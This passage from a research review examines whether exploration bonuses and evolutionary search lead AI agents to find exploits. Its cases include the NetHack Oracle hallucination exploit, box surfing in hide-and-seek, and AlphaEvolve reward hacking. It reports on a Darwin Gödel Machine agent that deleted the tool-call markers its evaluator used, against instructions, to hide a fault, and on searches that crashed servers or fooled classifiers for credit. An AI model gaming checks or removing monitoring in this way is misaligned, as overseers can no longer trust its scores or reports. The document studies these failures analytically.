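Random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy another with frozen weights, was partly a response to this problem. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so the copying network's error can in principle fall to zero. But a noisy display keeps producing unfamiliar inputs, and the copying network needs time to learn them.

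Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, using a four-room maze on an 11 by 11 grid. In one room, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random at every step, whatever the agent did. In the other rooms this number was always zero.

One study compared PPO plus random network distillation with SGCRL, which has no added novelty bonus. SGCRL gives the agent a single goal and learns a representation of each state. The agent heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. When it visits a place without finding the goal, further training makes that place's representation less like the goal's, so the agent tries somewhere else.

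| | PPO with random network distillation | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success with noise | about 11% | about 8% |
| Coverage without noise (121 cells) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Coverage with noise (371 cells) | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The agents with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, and kept doing so after they had found the goal. Their high coverage in the noisy maze is a sign of distraction, because the 371 cells count each position in the noisy room once for each range of the random number. Coverage of 0.91 means about 338 cells, but the maze has only 121 floor positions, so at least 217 of those cells were positions the agent had already visited, paired with a different random number.

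The agents spent a lot of time on the noise, but it reduced their success only slightly more than it reduced SGCRL's. SGCRL is a different training method, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the bonus. PPO without the bonus would have been a better control.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

An old remedy is to reward the agent when its prediction error falls, rather than rewarding the error itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A television that shows random pictures produces large errors, but the model never gets better at predicting them, so the agent earns no bonus for watching.

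Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a modern version called learning progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. A second network estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference between the two errors on a logarithmic scale:

bonus = expected log(earlier error) − log(current error)

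If the error in predicting what lies behind a door falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the error for a television stays at around 0.5, its bonus averages about zero, even though its current error is larger than the door's. The second network estimates an average error because some random pictures happen to be closer to the prediction than others. Comparing with a single earlier error could give a negative bonus even when the model had learned something.

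Hou and colleagues tested learning progress monitoring on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 steps. They also tested the remedy that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had proposed, which estimates how noisy each outcome is and subtracts this estimate from the squared error. With that remedy, the bonuses took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then they differed between the two kinds of pair, so an agent would have favoured the random digits.

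A second test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows five of the seven methods they tested.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
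|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress monitoring lost the least coverage, but four of its six rivals covered more when there was no noise. Its lead in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs, and this method's coverage varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The method's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

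The method appears to fix the main fault, endless reward for noise. It can still reward an agent for learning things unrelated to the task, such as the repeating pattern of an animation, but that reward should run out once the model has learned the pattern. In the earlier shared-cache example, the bonus would last only while the agent's model was getting better at predicting what the cache returned.

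### Which bonuses reward variety without information

In the alarm world from Viteri and colleagues, described earlier, the agent must choose between inspecting an alarm and playing with a display. Either way, it can still hear the alarm if it rings. Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by what an agent could reconstruct from its record. An agent that inspected the alarm can simulate the display by tossing coins, because it knows the display's rule. But an agent that played with the display can't work out what the inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never. Inspection is strictly better exploration by this standard, yet several common bonuses favour the display.

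| Bonus | What earns it after the first step | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, over 64 steps or more | Seeing a wider range of symbols | Display |
| Surprise | Random colours on the display | Display |
| Empowerment (how much the agent's actions affect what it observes) | Control over the digit shown | Display |
| Information gain, with later rewards discounted | Learning more about the alarm | Inspection |

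The surprise bonus is the clearest example. Each new colour is a fair coin toss, so the agent earns one bit of surprise every time the display changes, for ever. It learns nothing about the world from the colour, because it already knew the odds.

Information gain instead measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. The display earns nothing by this measure, while inspection earns one bit immediately. But over unlimited time, with no discount for delay, both choices earn exactly two bits in total, because an agent that keeps listening either hears the alarm or becomes almost certain that it will never ring. Information gain therefore favours inspection only if earlier knowledge counts for more.

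Other measures of changing beliefs can also go wrong. Suppose an agent is uncertain about four fair coin tosses, which gives 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four results at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. A bonus could add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 worlds. Learning all four results at once changes them by a total of 1.875. Learning three results separately changes them by 1 each time, for a total of 3, so the bonus is larger for the action that teaches the agent less.

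If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability, total information gain rewards every genuine improvement in exploration. But Hou and colleagues note that it requires a probability distribution over models of the environment, which is computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. Practical systems therefore tend to use bonuses that are easier to compute, some of which also reward noise.

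Viteri and colleagues say that AI assistants contributed to the proofs of these theorems. They published the theorems in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

### A trapped agent searches less of the world

An agent that spends its time watching a television has less time to find anything else, including other exploits. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the loss of exploration by counting the distinct states each agent visited in small grid worlds with four or six rooms. Without a television, agents with a plain prediction-error bonus explored about as well as agents whose bonus subtracted estimated noise, and both explored more than agents with no bonus. When agents could switch on a noisy television, only those with the noise correction still explored much of the world.

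In the car experiment, coverage with inverse-dynamics features fell from about 91 percent to 13 percent when noise was available. If an exploit were equally likely to lie in any of the 100 regions, the agent's chance of entering the region containing it would fall by the same amount. This calculation is only an illustration, since the experiment contained no exploit and entering a region doesn't guarantee finding an exploit there.

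It is less clear that a trapped agent would find fewer exploits than an agent with no bonus at all. In the nine-room maze, agents with no bonus never reached the goal, even without a television to distract them, while some agents with a bonus eventually reached it despite the television. Even a badly distracted agent was probably better off there than one with no bonus. The opposite could easily be true on a task where the ordinary reward already guides the agent well, because the bonus would add little except distraction.

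This makes it harder to compare the number of exploits found with and without a bonus. A low count with the bonus might mean that the bonus doesn't encourage exploits, or that the agent spent most of its training collecting the bonus from a source of constant novelty, such as a noisy television. Measuring how much of the environment the agent covered would help tell these apart.

### Novelty that nobody charges for

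A bonus also gives an agent a reason to use anything that produces novelty, whether or not it helps with the task. Bastankhah and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added a third dimension to their maze. The agent could move freely in that dimension, but the start and goal were on the same level and the best route never left it. After 300,000 steps, agents with random network distillation had visited about 65 percent of the 1,331 cells, compared with about 40 percent for SGCRL. As before, the two methods differ in more than the bonus.

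Agents trained to seek surprise can also reach parts of a program that its designers never expected anyone to reach. Burda and colleagues trained both players in Pong this way, with no reward for winning. The rallies grew so long that they reached a limit in the emulator, the software that runs the game. The background then began to change colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions. The bonus led to the long rallies, but there is no sign that the agents had learned to seek the fault. Other training that produced equally long rallies would presumably have reached it too.

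A penalty for using resources could steer this search for novelty towards resources that aren't measured. This is an inference from how the rewards add up, because none of these experiments included such a penalty. Suppose a tool returns a random result that earns a bonus of 0.25 per call, and β is 0.1. Each call then adds 0.025 to the total reward. If the call uses three seconds of processor time, penalized at 0.01 per second, the penalty is 0.03 and the agent loses 0.005 overall. If the same tool runs on another machine whose processor time isn't measured, there is no penalty and the agent keeps the full 0.025.

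The same bonus would therefore discourage the measured tool and encourage the unmeasured one, even if neither helped with the task. The bonus could also do more to sustain a behavior than it did in the cache example, where it had almost disappeared by the hundredth read. An agent would keep earning it on every call to a random tool, so training could make those calls frequent and keep them frequent without reinforcement from the task reward.

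The inference depends on the type of bonus. Rewarding learning progress would remove most of the incentive to call a tool that returns random results, because the agent's model would never get better at predicting them. A language-model agent could still earn that bonus for a long time by using a tool with varied but learnable results, such as a large file system or a search engine.

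## Has stronger exploration found exploits that weaker search missed?

The best evidence comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on several NetHack tasks with an exploration reward based on a language model's preferences. On one task, these agents found an exploit that agents trained on the task reward alone did not.

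### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. Finding the Oracle gave a reward of 50, and nothing else was rewarded. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Motif builds its exploration reward from the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small network to score messages in line with these preferences. During the agent's training, messages that scored below the median earned nothing. The others earned:

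bonus = message score ÷ (number of times the message has appeared in this episode)³

A message therefore receives its full score the first time it appears, an eighth of that score the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. This rewards variety, but only the kinds that the language model rates as promising.

With this bonus added to the task reward, agents succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts, averaged over ten training runs. But they almost never went below the first level. Instead, they survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed and ate it and began to hallucinate, which made monsters look like other characters. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it until, if they survived long enough, it looked like the Oracle. The environment counted this as a success because it only checked whether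 a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle.

The task reward was almost certainly enough to keep the agent using this exploit once it had found it. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and the bonus by 0.1, so one success added 500 to the total, while a message scoring one standard deviation above average added only 0.1 the first time it appeared. If the bonus made a difference, it probably did so by helping the agent discover the exploit.

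### Was it the exploration that mattered?

Klissarov and colleagues also tested three established exploration bonuses, including random network distillation. They tried a wide range of weights for each, but none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. Evidently, not every exploration bonus would find the exploit.

The most useful control gave every message a value of 1, which removed the language model's judgement. It made no meaningful progress either. It probably still divided each message's reward by the number of times it had appeared, which would make it a plain novelty bonus for messages. If so, novelty alone was not enough, and the language model's preferences must have mattered.

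Those preferences happened to favour several steps of the exploit. The highest-scoring messages included "You kill the newt!" and prompts asking whether to eat a rat's corpse, so the bonus rewarded the agent for killing monsters and standing over their corpses. It also seems to have trained the agent to survive, since in the ordinary game, agents trained on the bonus alone lived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the game's score. A reward for fighting and staying alive, with no novelty term, might have led to the same exploit.

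Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the instructions to the language model, for example by asking it to comment on its uncertainty, while keeping their meaning almost the same. Agents trained with the resulting bonus learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Both versions rewarded exploration in the same way, so the difference came from which discoveries earned more reward.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped counting successes that happened while the agent was hallucinating. Agents with both the bonus and the task reward still found the Oracle, though less often than before. The bonus therefore let agents find both the exploit and the intended solution on a task where other methods had achieved neither. By the definition given at the start, this makes the bonus an amplifier of both, with no sign that it favoured exploits in general.

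A change to the game may also have helped the agent find the exploit. Agents in the standard version could not eat most of the items they carried, so the researchers added an action for eating one of them at random. They did not test whether the agent would have found the exploit without it.

The same bonus also made another unintended strategy less common. A NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from making kills the player could have scored. Agents trained on the game's score killed the pet in 99.4 percent of games. Agents trained with Motif's bonus did so in 33.4 percent, although this figure varied widely between runs, and they still scored higher. The language model's preferences probably explain this as well, because messages about attacking a kitten ranked among the lowest.

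The experiment gives strong evidence that Motif's reward led to the Oracle exploit, because agents without that reward failed to find it on the same task. It gives much weaker evidence that exploration was the reason, because the reward also taught agents to fight and drew on a large language model's knowledge of NetHack, which none of the rival bonuses could use.

### Competition without an exploration bonus

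In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents found exploits without any reward for reaching new states. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated play area with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Training included a small entropy bonus, but no reward for exploring or using objects.

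The earliest exploit needed very little skill. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the play area had no boundaries, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.

Later strategies came from each team responding to the other:

| Approximate episodes of training | New strategy |
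|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them in place |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes |

Box surfing relied on a simulator flaw that let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. If an agent stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. Seekers climbed onto a box from a locked ramp, rode it to the fort and jumped in. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

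Competition gave the seekers a reason to surf. While they could still drag a ramp to the fort, surfing gained them little. Once the hiders had locked the ramps far away, the seekers were penalized at almost every step of an ordinary chase, and a way over the walls became much more valuable. The hiders' removal of ramps through the outer wall, described earlier, also weakened the seekers. In both cases, the opponents changed which actions were worth trying, which a novelty bonus would not do in the same way.

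The amount of training also mattered. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final strategy. If they had stopped at 200 million episodes, they would have reported no box surfing. Any comparison of exploration methods on this game would need to run long enough to include such late discoveries.

The experiments also varied how much the environment changed between episodes. All three versions with randomly placed walls produced the full sequence of six strategies, including surfing. The four versions without those walls produced at most four strategies, so none reached surfing. The versions used nearly the same game and the same batch size, so the comparison suggests that a varied environment can help agents discover an exploit. But the walls also gave hiders somewhere to build and seekers something to climb over, so the greater variety may not be the cause.

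More information during training had a similar effect. In the standard set-up, the network that estimated future reward received information about the whole play area, including objects hidden from the agent. When the researchers limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got beyond using ramps. Agents that learn more slowly can miss an exploit because they never reach the situation in which it becomes useful.

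### What the curious agents did instead

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this world with exploration bonuses instead of the hide-and-seek reward. One group received a visit-count bonus, and another used random network distillation.

The result depended on what the bonus counted. When it counted only the positions of boxes, a single agent learned to move around the area and push boxes. Adding the boxes' rotation and speed to the count reduced movement, and counting everything the agents could observe reduced it further. With so many details counted, small changes could make a state new, so agents had less need to move anything far. Random network distillation did slightly better than the count bonus in this last setting.

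The comparison does not show that competition finds exploits that curiosity misses, because the researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved and did not count exploits in either group. The curious agents also had no opponents to defeat, so getting into a fort brought no reward beyond novelty. For four of the five tests of what agents had learned, the curious agents had trained in a world without ramps, so they could not have used a ramp to start surfing or pushed one through a wall.

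A fair test would give every agent the hide-and-seek reward and some of them an exploration bonus as well. Without such a test, box surfing shows only that agents can find this kind of exploit without an exploration bonus.

### A penalty that slowed an unintended strategy

Another game in the same study gives some evidence about how agents respond to a penalty. Seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost reward whenever seekers collected it. The seekers could not move during the opening phase, and the researchers expected hiders to use this time to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

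The researchers varied a penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer walls. The trapping strategy took about 35 billion samples of experience to appear with no penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied after the opening phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout.

The penalty therefore made discovery about four times slower but did not prevent it. Under the full penalty, hiders also found a way to reduce it by staying near the centre and using a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The penalty applied to the hiders' positions but not to their use of boxes. The study does not give the number of training runs behind these figures, so the exact ratios may be partly due to chance. Even so, this is a direct example of agents switching to an unpenalised strategy when a penalty makes the obvious one less rewarding, and it happened without an exploration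 bonus.

### Bugs deep inside Montezuma's Revenge

Some exploits lie so far into a game that only a strong explorer is likely to find them. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) built *Go-Explore*, a method for reaching such places in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. They argued that exploration bonuses have two weaknesses. The bonus for an area fades as the agent visits it, so an agent that leaves before it has finished exploring has little reward for going back. If it does try to return, its random exploratory actions can spoil a route that requires precise timing.

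Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at that size as one place. It picks a place from the archive, restores the simulator to that point, and takes random actions from there. It stores any new place along with the route to it, and replaces an old route when it finds a better one. A later stage trains a neural network to imitate the best routes under less predictable conditions.

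Go-Explore adds nothing to the reward, so it is not an exploration bonus. It is closer to quality-diversity search, with places in the game taking the role of different behaviours. It averaged 43,763 points without any game-specific knowledge, while the best earlier methods with exploration bonuses averaged around 11,500.

It also reliably found an exploit. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the top-scoring route used a bug in the treasure room, where a level ends. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the imitation stage, which copies the highest-scoring routes and would otherwise presumably have trained the network to use the bug.

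That is a rate of 89 percent, but there is no comparable rate for other methods. The best of them had solved the first level in only 10 percent of runs, so they would rarely have had the chance to use this bug. Computing power alone does not seem to explain the difference in how far the methods got, because those without exploration bonuses had failed to complete the level even in runs of up to 22 billion frames.

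However, Go-Explore's ability to restore the simulator may explain part of this result. It could return to the same moment and try again under identical conditions, which makes it easier to find and repeat a bug that depends on exact timing. Most competing algorithms had to play from the start each time and cope with random variation. The evolved Q*bert agent described earlier could not restore the simulator in its evaluation games, and it failed to trigger its bug in most of them.

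### Spending lives that cost nothing

*First return, then explore* (2020), a later study of the same method, found other problems in the game. One was that the score counter rolled over when the score became high enough. No earlier method had scored nearly enough to trigger this bug, but it was not an exploit, since resetting the counter does not help an agent that is trying to score.

The study also tested a version of Go-Explore that returned to earlier places by playing the game instead of restoring the simulator. These agents learned to lose lives on purpose. Dying let them get past hazards or return to the entrance of a room more quickly, and the reward did not penalize losing lives.

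This caused an unexpected problem. A bug in the emulator stopped an agent on its last life from moving to the next level, and the agents often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare. The researchers dealt with both problems by ending the game at the first death. This left agents with no extra lives to use up, which is a more reliable fix than trying to choose the right penalty for losing one.

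It is less clear that exploration led the agents to sacrifice lives. Any agent trained to reach places quickly, with no penalty for dying, would have a reason to do so. The study describes the behaviour in the version that had to travel back to earlier places, where losing a life could be a shortcut. A version that returned by restoring the simulator would not need that shortcut.

### A bug that nobody had reported

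*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an exploit in Montezuma's Revenge that researchers had not documented, despite years of work on the game. The study used a tree search guided by uncertainty. In one room of each level, the agent could jump left from a rope and touch a platform where a skull rolled back and forth. If the agent was carrying a key, the game took the key and gave a reward, as if the agent had used it properly.

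A key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent could fetch it again and repeat the trick indefinitely. This kept the agent on the same level and prevented further exploration, much as the noisy-TV trap does. The researchers had to check for the bug whenever the agent earned a reward.

Earlier agents may also have triggered this undocumented bug. They could have touched the platform occasionally without anyone noticing, particularly if they never learned to fetch the key again. To establish whether the new search found something weaker methods had missed, someone would have to check recordings of earlier agents or run them again with a detector for the bug.

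### What an agent already knows

Prior knowledge can also change which exploits an agent finds. In one Minecraft case, a broadly pretrained model found a way to get credit for items it had never crafted, while a model specialised in early play did not. The specialised model may have started out so likely to craft items properly that it rarely tried anything else, while the broader model started with a wider range of behaviour.

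This comparison is between starting points, so it gives no estimate of what an exploration bonus would add. It does suggest that when experiments use different models with and without a bonus, a difference in exploits could come from what the models learned beforehand. The NetHack results also suggest this, because the 70-billion-parameter language model produced agents that "found" the Oracle much more consistently than those produced by the smaller versions.

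### Which cases are real comparisons

Only the NetHack study compared several exploration rewards on a task where one of them led to an exploit. The other cases either have no matching run with weaker exploration or varied something other than exploration.

| Case | What the evidence compares | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating the Oracle | Motif, other bonuses and no bonus on the same task | Combat skill, knowledge of NetHack, rewards for steps of the exploit |
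| Box surfing | Different versions of the game, with no added novelty bonus | Competition, long training, layout of the walls |
| Treasure-room bug | Go-Explore and published results from other methods | Restoring the simulator, greater progress through the game |
| Rewarded contact with the skull platform | No matching runs | Earlier researchers may not have noticed it |
| Uncrafted Minecraft items | Two pretrained models | Different knowledge and habits |

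Skill is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. An agent had to survive for thousands of turns to hallucinate the Oracle, and seekers had to master ramps before they could surf. Anything that makes agents better at a game, including an exploration bonus, will let them reach more of its flaws. A bonus could therefore increase the number of exploits without making agents at a given level of skill more likely to use them. Comparing agents at the same level of skill, as well as after the same amount of training, would help separate the effect of greater skill from a greater tendency to exploit flaws.

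## Does evolutionary search with language models find loopholes in its scoring?

Evolutionary search with language models does find loopholes in its scoring, often enough that regular users describe it as a common problem. These searches have redefined the length of a list, crashed servers and filled an archive with mislabelled puzzles, and the scoring rewarded all three. Whether exploration pressure was responsible is much less clear, because most of these cases have no matching run without that pressure.

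### How the search works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better Python programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a problem statement that explains the goal in ordinary language, a starting program that is usually simple and unoptimised, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. The system cannot edit the evaluation function.

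The system then repeatedly puts earlier programs into a language model's prompt, has the model rewrite the code, scores the result with the evaluation function, and stores it in an archive as a possible parent for later programs. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody can read them all.

One standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then adds up the radii. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied this problem and others using ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

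Evolutionary search can encourage exploration in several ways. The archive keeps programs that score below the current best, which gives the model a chance to improve an unusual approach. ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve choose parent programs for a mix of high scores and diversity. ShinkaEvolve can also split its programs into separate subpopulations, called islands, so that one successful design doesn't replace all the others. Other systems use a novelty filter, which discards candidates that are too similar to stored ones. Developers can also ask for unusual ideas in the prompt.

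The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code, and it is designed to sometimes choose weaker agents as parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) made an agent more likely to become a parent if it scored well and less likely if it already had many working children. A simplified version of this rule would divide an agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children would get a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children would get 0.20, so the search would be twice as likely to choose the weaker agent.

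These methods affect which programs survive and which are given to the language model, but none adds a bonus to the task score, so they are closer to quality-diversity search than to an exploration bonus.

### A list with a false length

Older evolutionary methods relied mostly on random changes. A random edit can easily delete code, but it is much less likely to produce several new lines that work only in combination. Selection can't help until the last line is in place, because unfinished versions score no better. A language model can write all the lines at once because it has learned from many working programs how they fit together.

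One AlphaEvolve user reported an exploit of this kind, in which the system created a new type of list and redefined its length. For example, a task might be to find as many points as possible that meet some condition, with the length of the returned list as the score. Python lets a program define a new type of list with its own rule for reporting length. The evaluator would then compute the score using the candidate program's rule, which could return a million for a list of three points.

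The evaluation function stays as the user wrote it, so protecting it from edits doesn't prevent this. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would fix this particular flaw.

Informed changes also make complicated legitimate solutions easier to write. They could make exploits a smaller share of candidates if the model mostly writes conventional code. The list shows that a language model can find an exploit that random mutation would be very unlikely to produce, but it doesn't show that language models find more exploits overall.

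### What the mathematicians reported

The list example comes from a study in which 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and have published several papers on their results. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them and analysed their messages and the system's logs.

The study describes reward hacking, the usual name for finding exploits, as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The study doesn't count the affected experiments, so "frequent" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent. Still, the researchers had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since they had built the interface and many worked at the company that made AlphaEvolve.

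Bäuerle and colleagues also tried to catch exploits before each search began, using a critique agent. This agent, a language model with its own instructions, checked the user's set-up for patterns known to lead to exploits, which AlphaEvolve's developers had collected from earlier work. Bäuerle and colleagues judged the agent effective at catching common exploits, but they don't say how many it caught, and they acknowledge that the evidence for several of their tools is limited.

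Exploits still commonly appeared during the search. A list of known patterns can't cover every flaw in a new evaluation function, and the search tests that function with thousands of programs. Users therefore often ran a short experiment first, checked the results, corrected the scoring and started again.

Some corrections made it easier for the search to improve gradually, which can open new loopholes. One participant wanted to cut every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. A score that only counted hyperplanes didn't measure progress toward a better answer. The participant raised the idea of giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that a 99 percent solution can be very different from a complete one.

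A member of the AlphaEvolve team then suggested a high penalty for missed edges. Suppose each hyperplane adds 1 point to a solution's score, lower scores are better, and the penalty is 10 times the fraction of edges missed. Five hyperplanes that miss 1 percent of the edges then score 5.1, which beats the score of 6 for a complete solution with six hyperplanes. If the penalty is 1,000 times the fraction missed, the incomplete solution scores 15 and loses. However, a very high penalty brings back some of the original difficulty.

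### Crashed servers and lucky scores

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design better probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve a method for generating jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that it gets past a model's safeguards.

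In early runs of the jailbreak search, AlphaEvolve sometimes found ways to generate prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring counted a missing response as a success, so these crashes earned credit. The team changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem.

This is much like the tic-tac-toe tournament described earlier, in which networks won by crashing their opponents. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm found that exploit in 1997 without a language model or a reward for diversity. In both cases the scoring counted a crash as a win, which may matter more than how the search generated its candidates.

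The probe search had trouble with noise instead. AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs, and the weighted error on new data fell from 3.53 percent for the starting design to 2.53 percent for the final one, a smaller improvement than the scores during the search had suggested. Training the same design again from a different random starting point can give a different error, so choosing the design with the best score partly selects for lucky starting points. Kramár and colleagues reduced this effect by training each design from several starting points.

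A lucky score can look like an exploit, since both give a high score with little real progress, but luck gives the search no strategy to repeat. Gideoni and colleagues found an example of a lucky score when they searched for scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Each scaffold answered 30 competition mathematics questions three times, and the search kept the most accurate one. On the next year's questions, its accuracy fell by more than 10 percent, while that of a simple method that took the most common of several answers fell by only about 5 percent.

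Luck could account for much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the model would have to answer each question more than 60 times to reduce the standard deviation of its measured accuracy to half a percentage point. With three answers per question, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy by chance alone.

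Testing more candidates makes this worse, no matter how the search generates them. Scoring the winner again usually distinguishes luck from an exploit, because a lucky score tends to fall while a reliable exploit keeps its high score.

The probe search also encouraged exploration, with one prompt asking the model for a "crazy" idea that nobody else would think of. Late in the run, the best programs had comments about obscure concepts such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think the prompt was probably responsible, but they don't compare it with a run that used a plainer prompt. The comments were not exploits, since they don't affect what a program does, and the final design still did better on new data than the starting one.

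### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. A chosen agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model behind the agents stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used the system to improve performance on coding tests, but they also tried it on a fault in the language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, such as a report that a program had passed its tests.

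The researchers measured this fault by having the agent's code add markers to its records whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted that as an imitated tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points for avoiding this and using its tools properly.

One agent got the full 2 points by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This hid the fault from the evaluator without fixing it. The best honest attempt scored lower, at 1.67. That agent improved how it detected and removed false tool output, which Zhang and colleagues considered genuine progress.

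The agents couldn't see the functions that checked for the fault. Zhang and colleagues say that exploits were more frequent when agents could see these functions, but give no figures. This suggests that information about the scoring affects how often agents find exploits, even when the exploration method stays the same.

The archive probably helped the search reach this agent, which was number 114 in the run but only two modifications away from the starting agent. If the numbers follow the order of creation, the search must have gone back to a very early version to create it. A search that always modified the latest agent would have moved far from that version by then.

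The exploit was only two modifications from the start, so it was fairly easy to reach. A search without an archive might have found it too, either earlier or by another route, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a search for this task.

### Archives that filled with false entries

A MAP-Elites archive keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid. A search can exploit both the label that decides which cell a candidate belongs in and the score that decides whether it stays there. Dharna and colleagues describe a case of each.

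ACES generates Python programming puzzles and tries to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten programming skills. Ten skills, each either required or not, give 1,024 combinations. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution for a chosen combination. After the system checks that the solution works, a second model reads the code and labels the skills it requires, which determines the puzzle's place in the archive.

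In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began adding comments that described a puzzle as requiring complex skills, such as tree traversal, even when the code was simple and didn't involve them. The labelling model repeated these descriptions. Most of the archive filled up and the puzzles appeared very varied, but much of that variety was only in the comments. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the Python solution, without the comments.

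This exploit depended on the pressure for diversity, because a search that rewarded only working puzzles would have given no advantage to false claims about which skills they needed. Like the television in the noisy-TV trap, the false comments counted as novelty without providing what the designers wanted from novelty.

Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. Its first version scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of how likely the response was to be unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found strange prompts that confused both the target model and the classifier, which marked safe responses as unsafe. As a result, the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The team replaced the probability score with a judge that makes comparisons, which was harder to fool.

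In this case, a search for the single highest score would also have been rewarded for confusing the classifier. The archive may have made the damage more widespread, because a misleading prompt only had to beat the prompt in its own cell. Many different misleading prompts could survive this way, while an ordinary search might have ended with a few versions of one. This is only a plausible guess without a run that used the same classifier but no archive.

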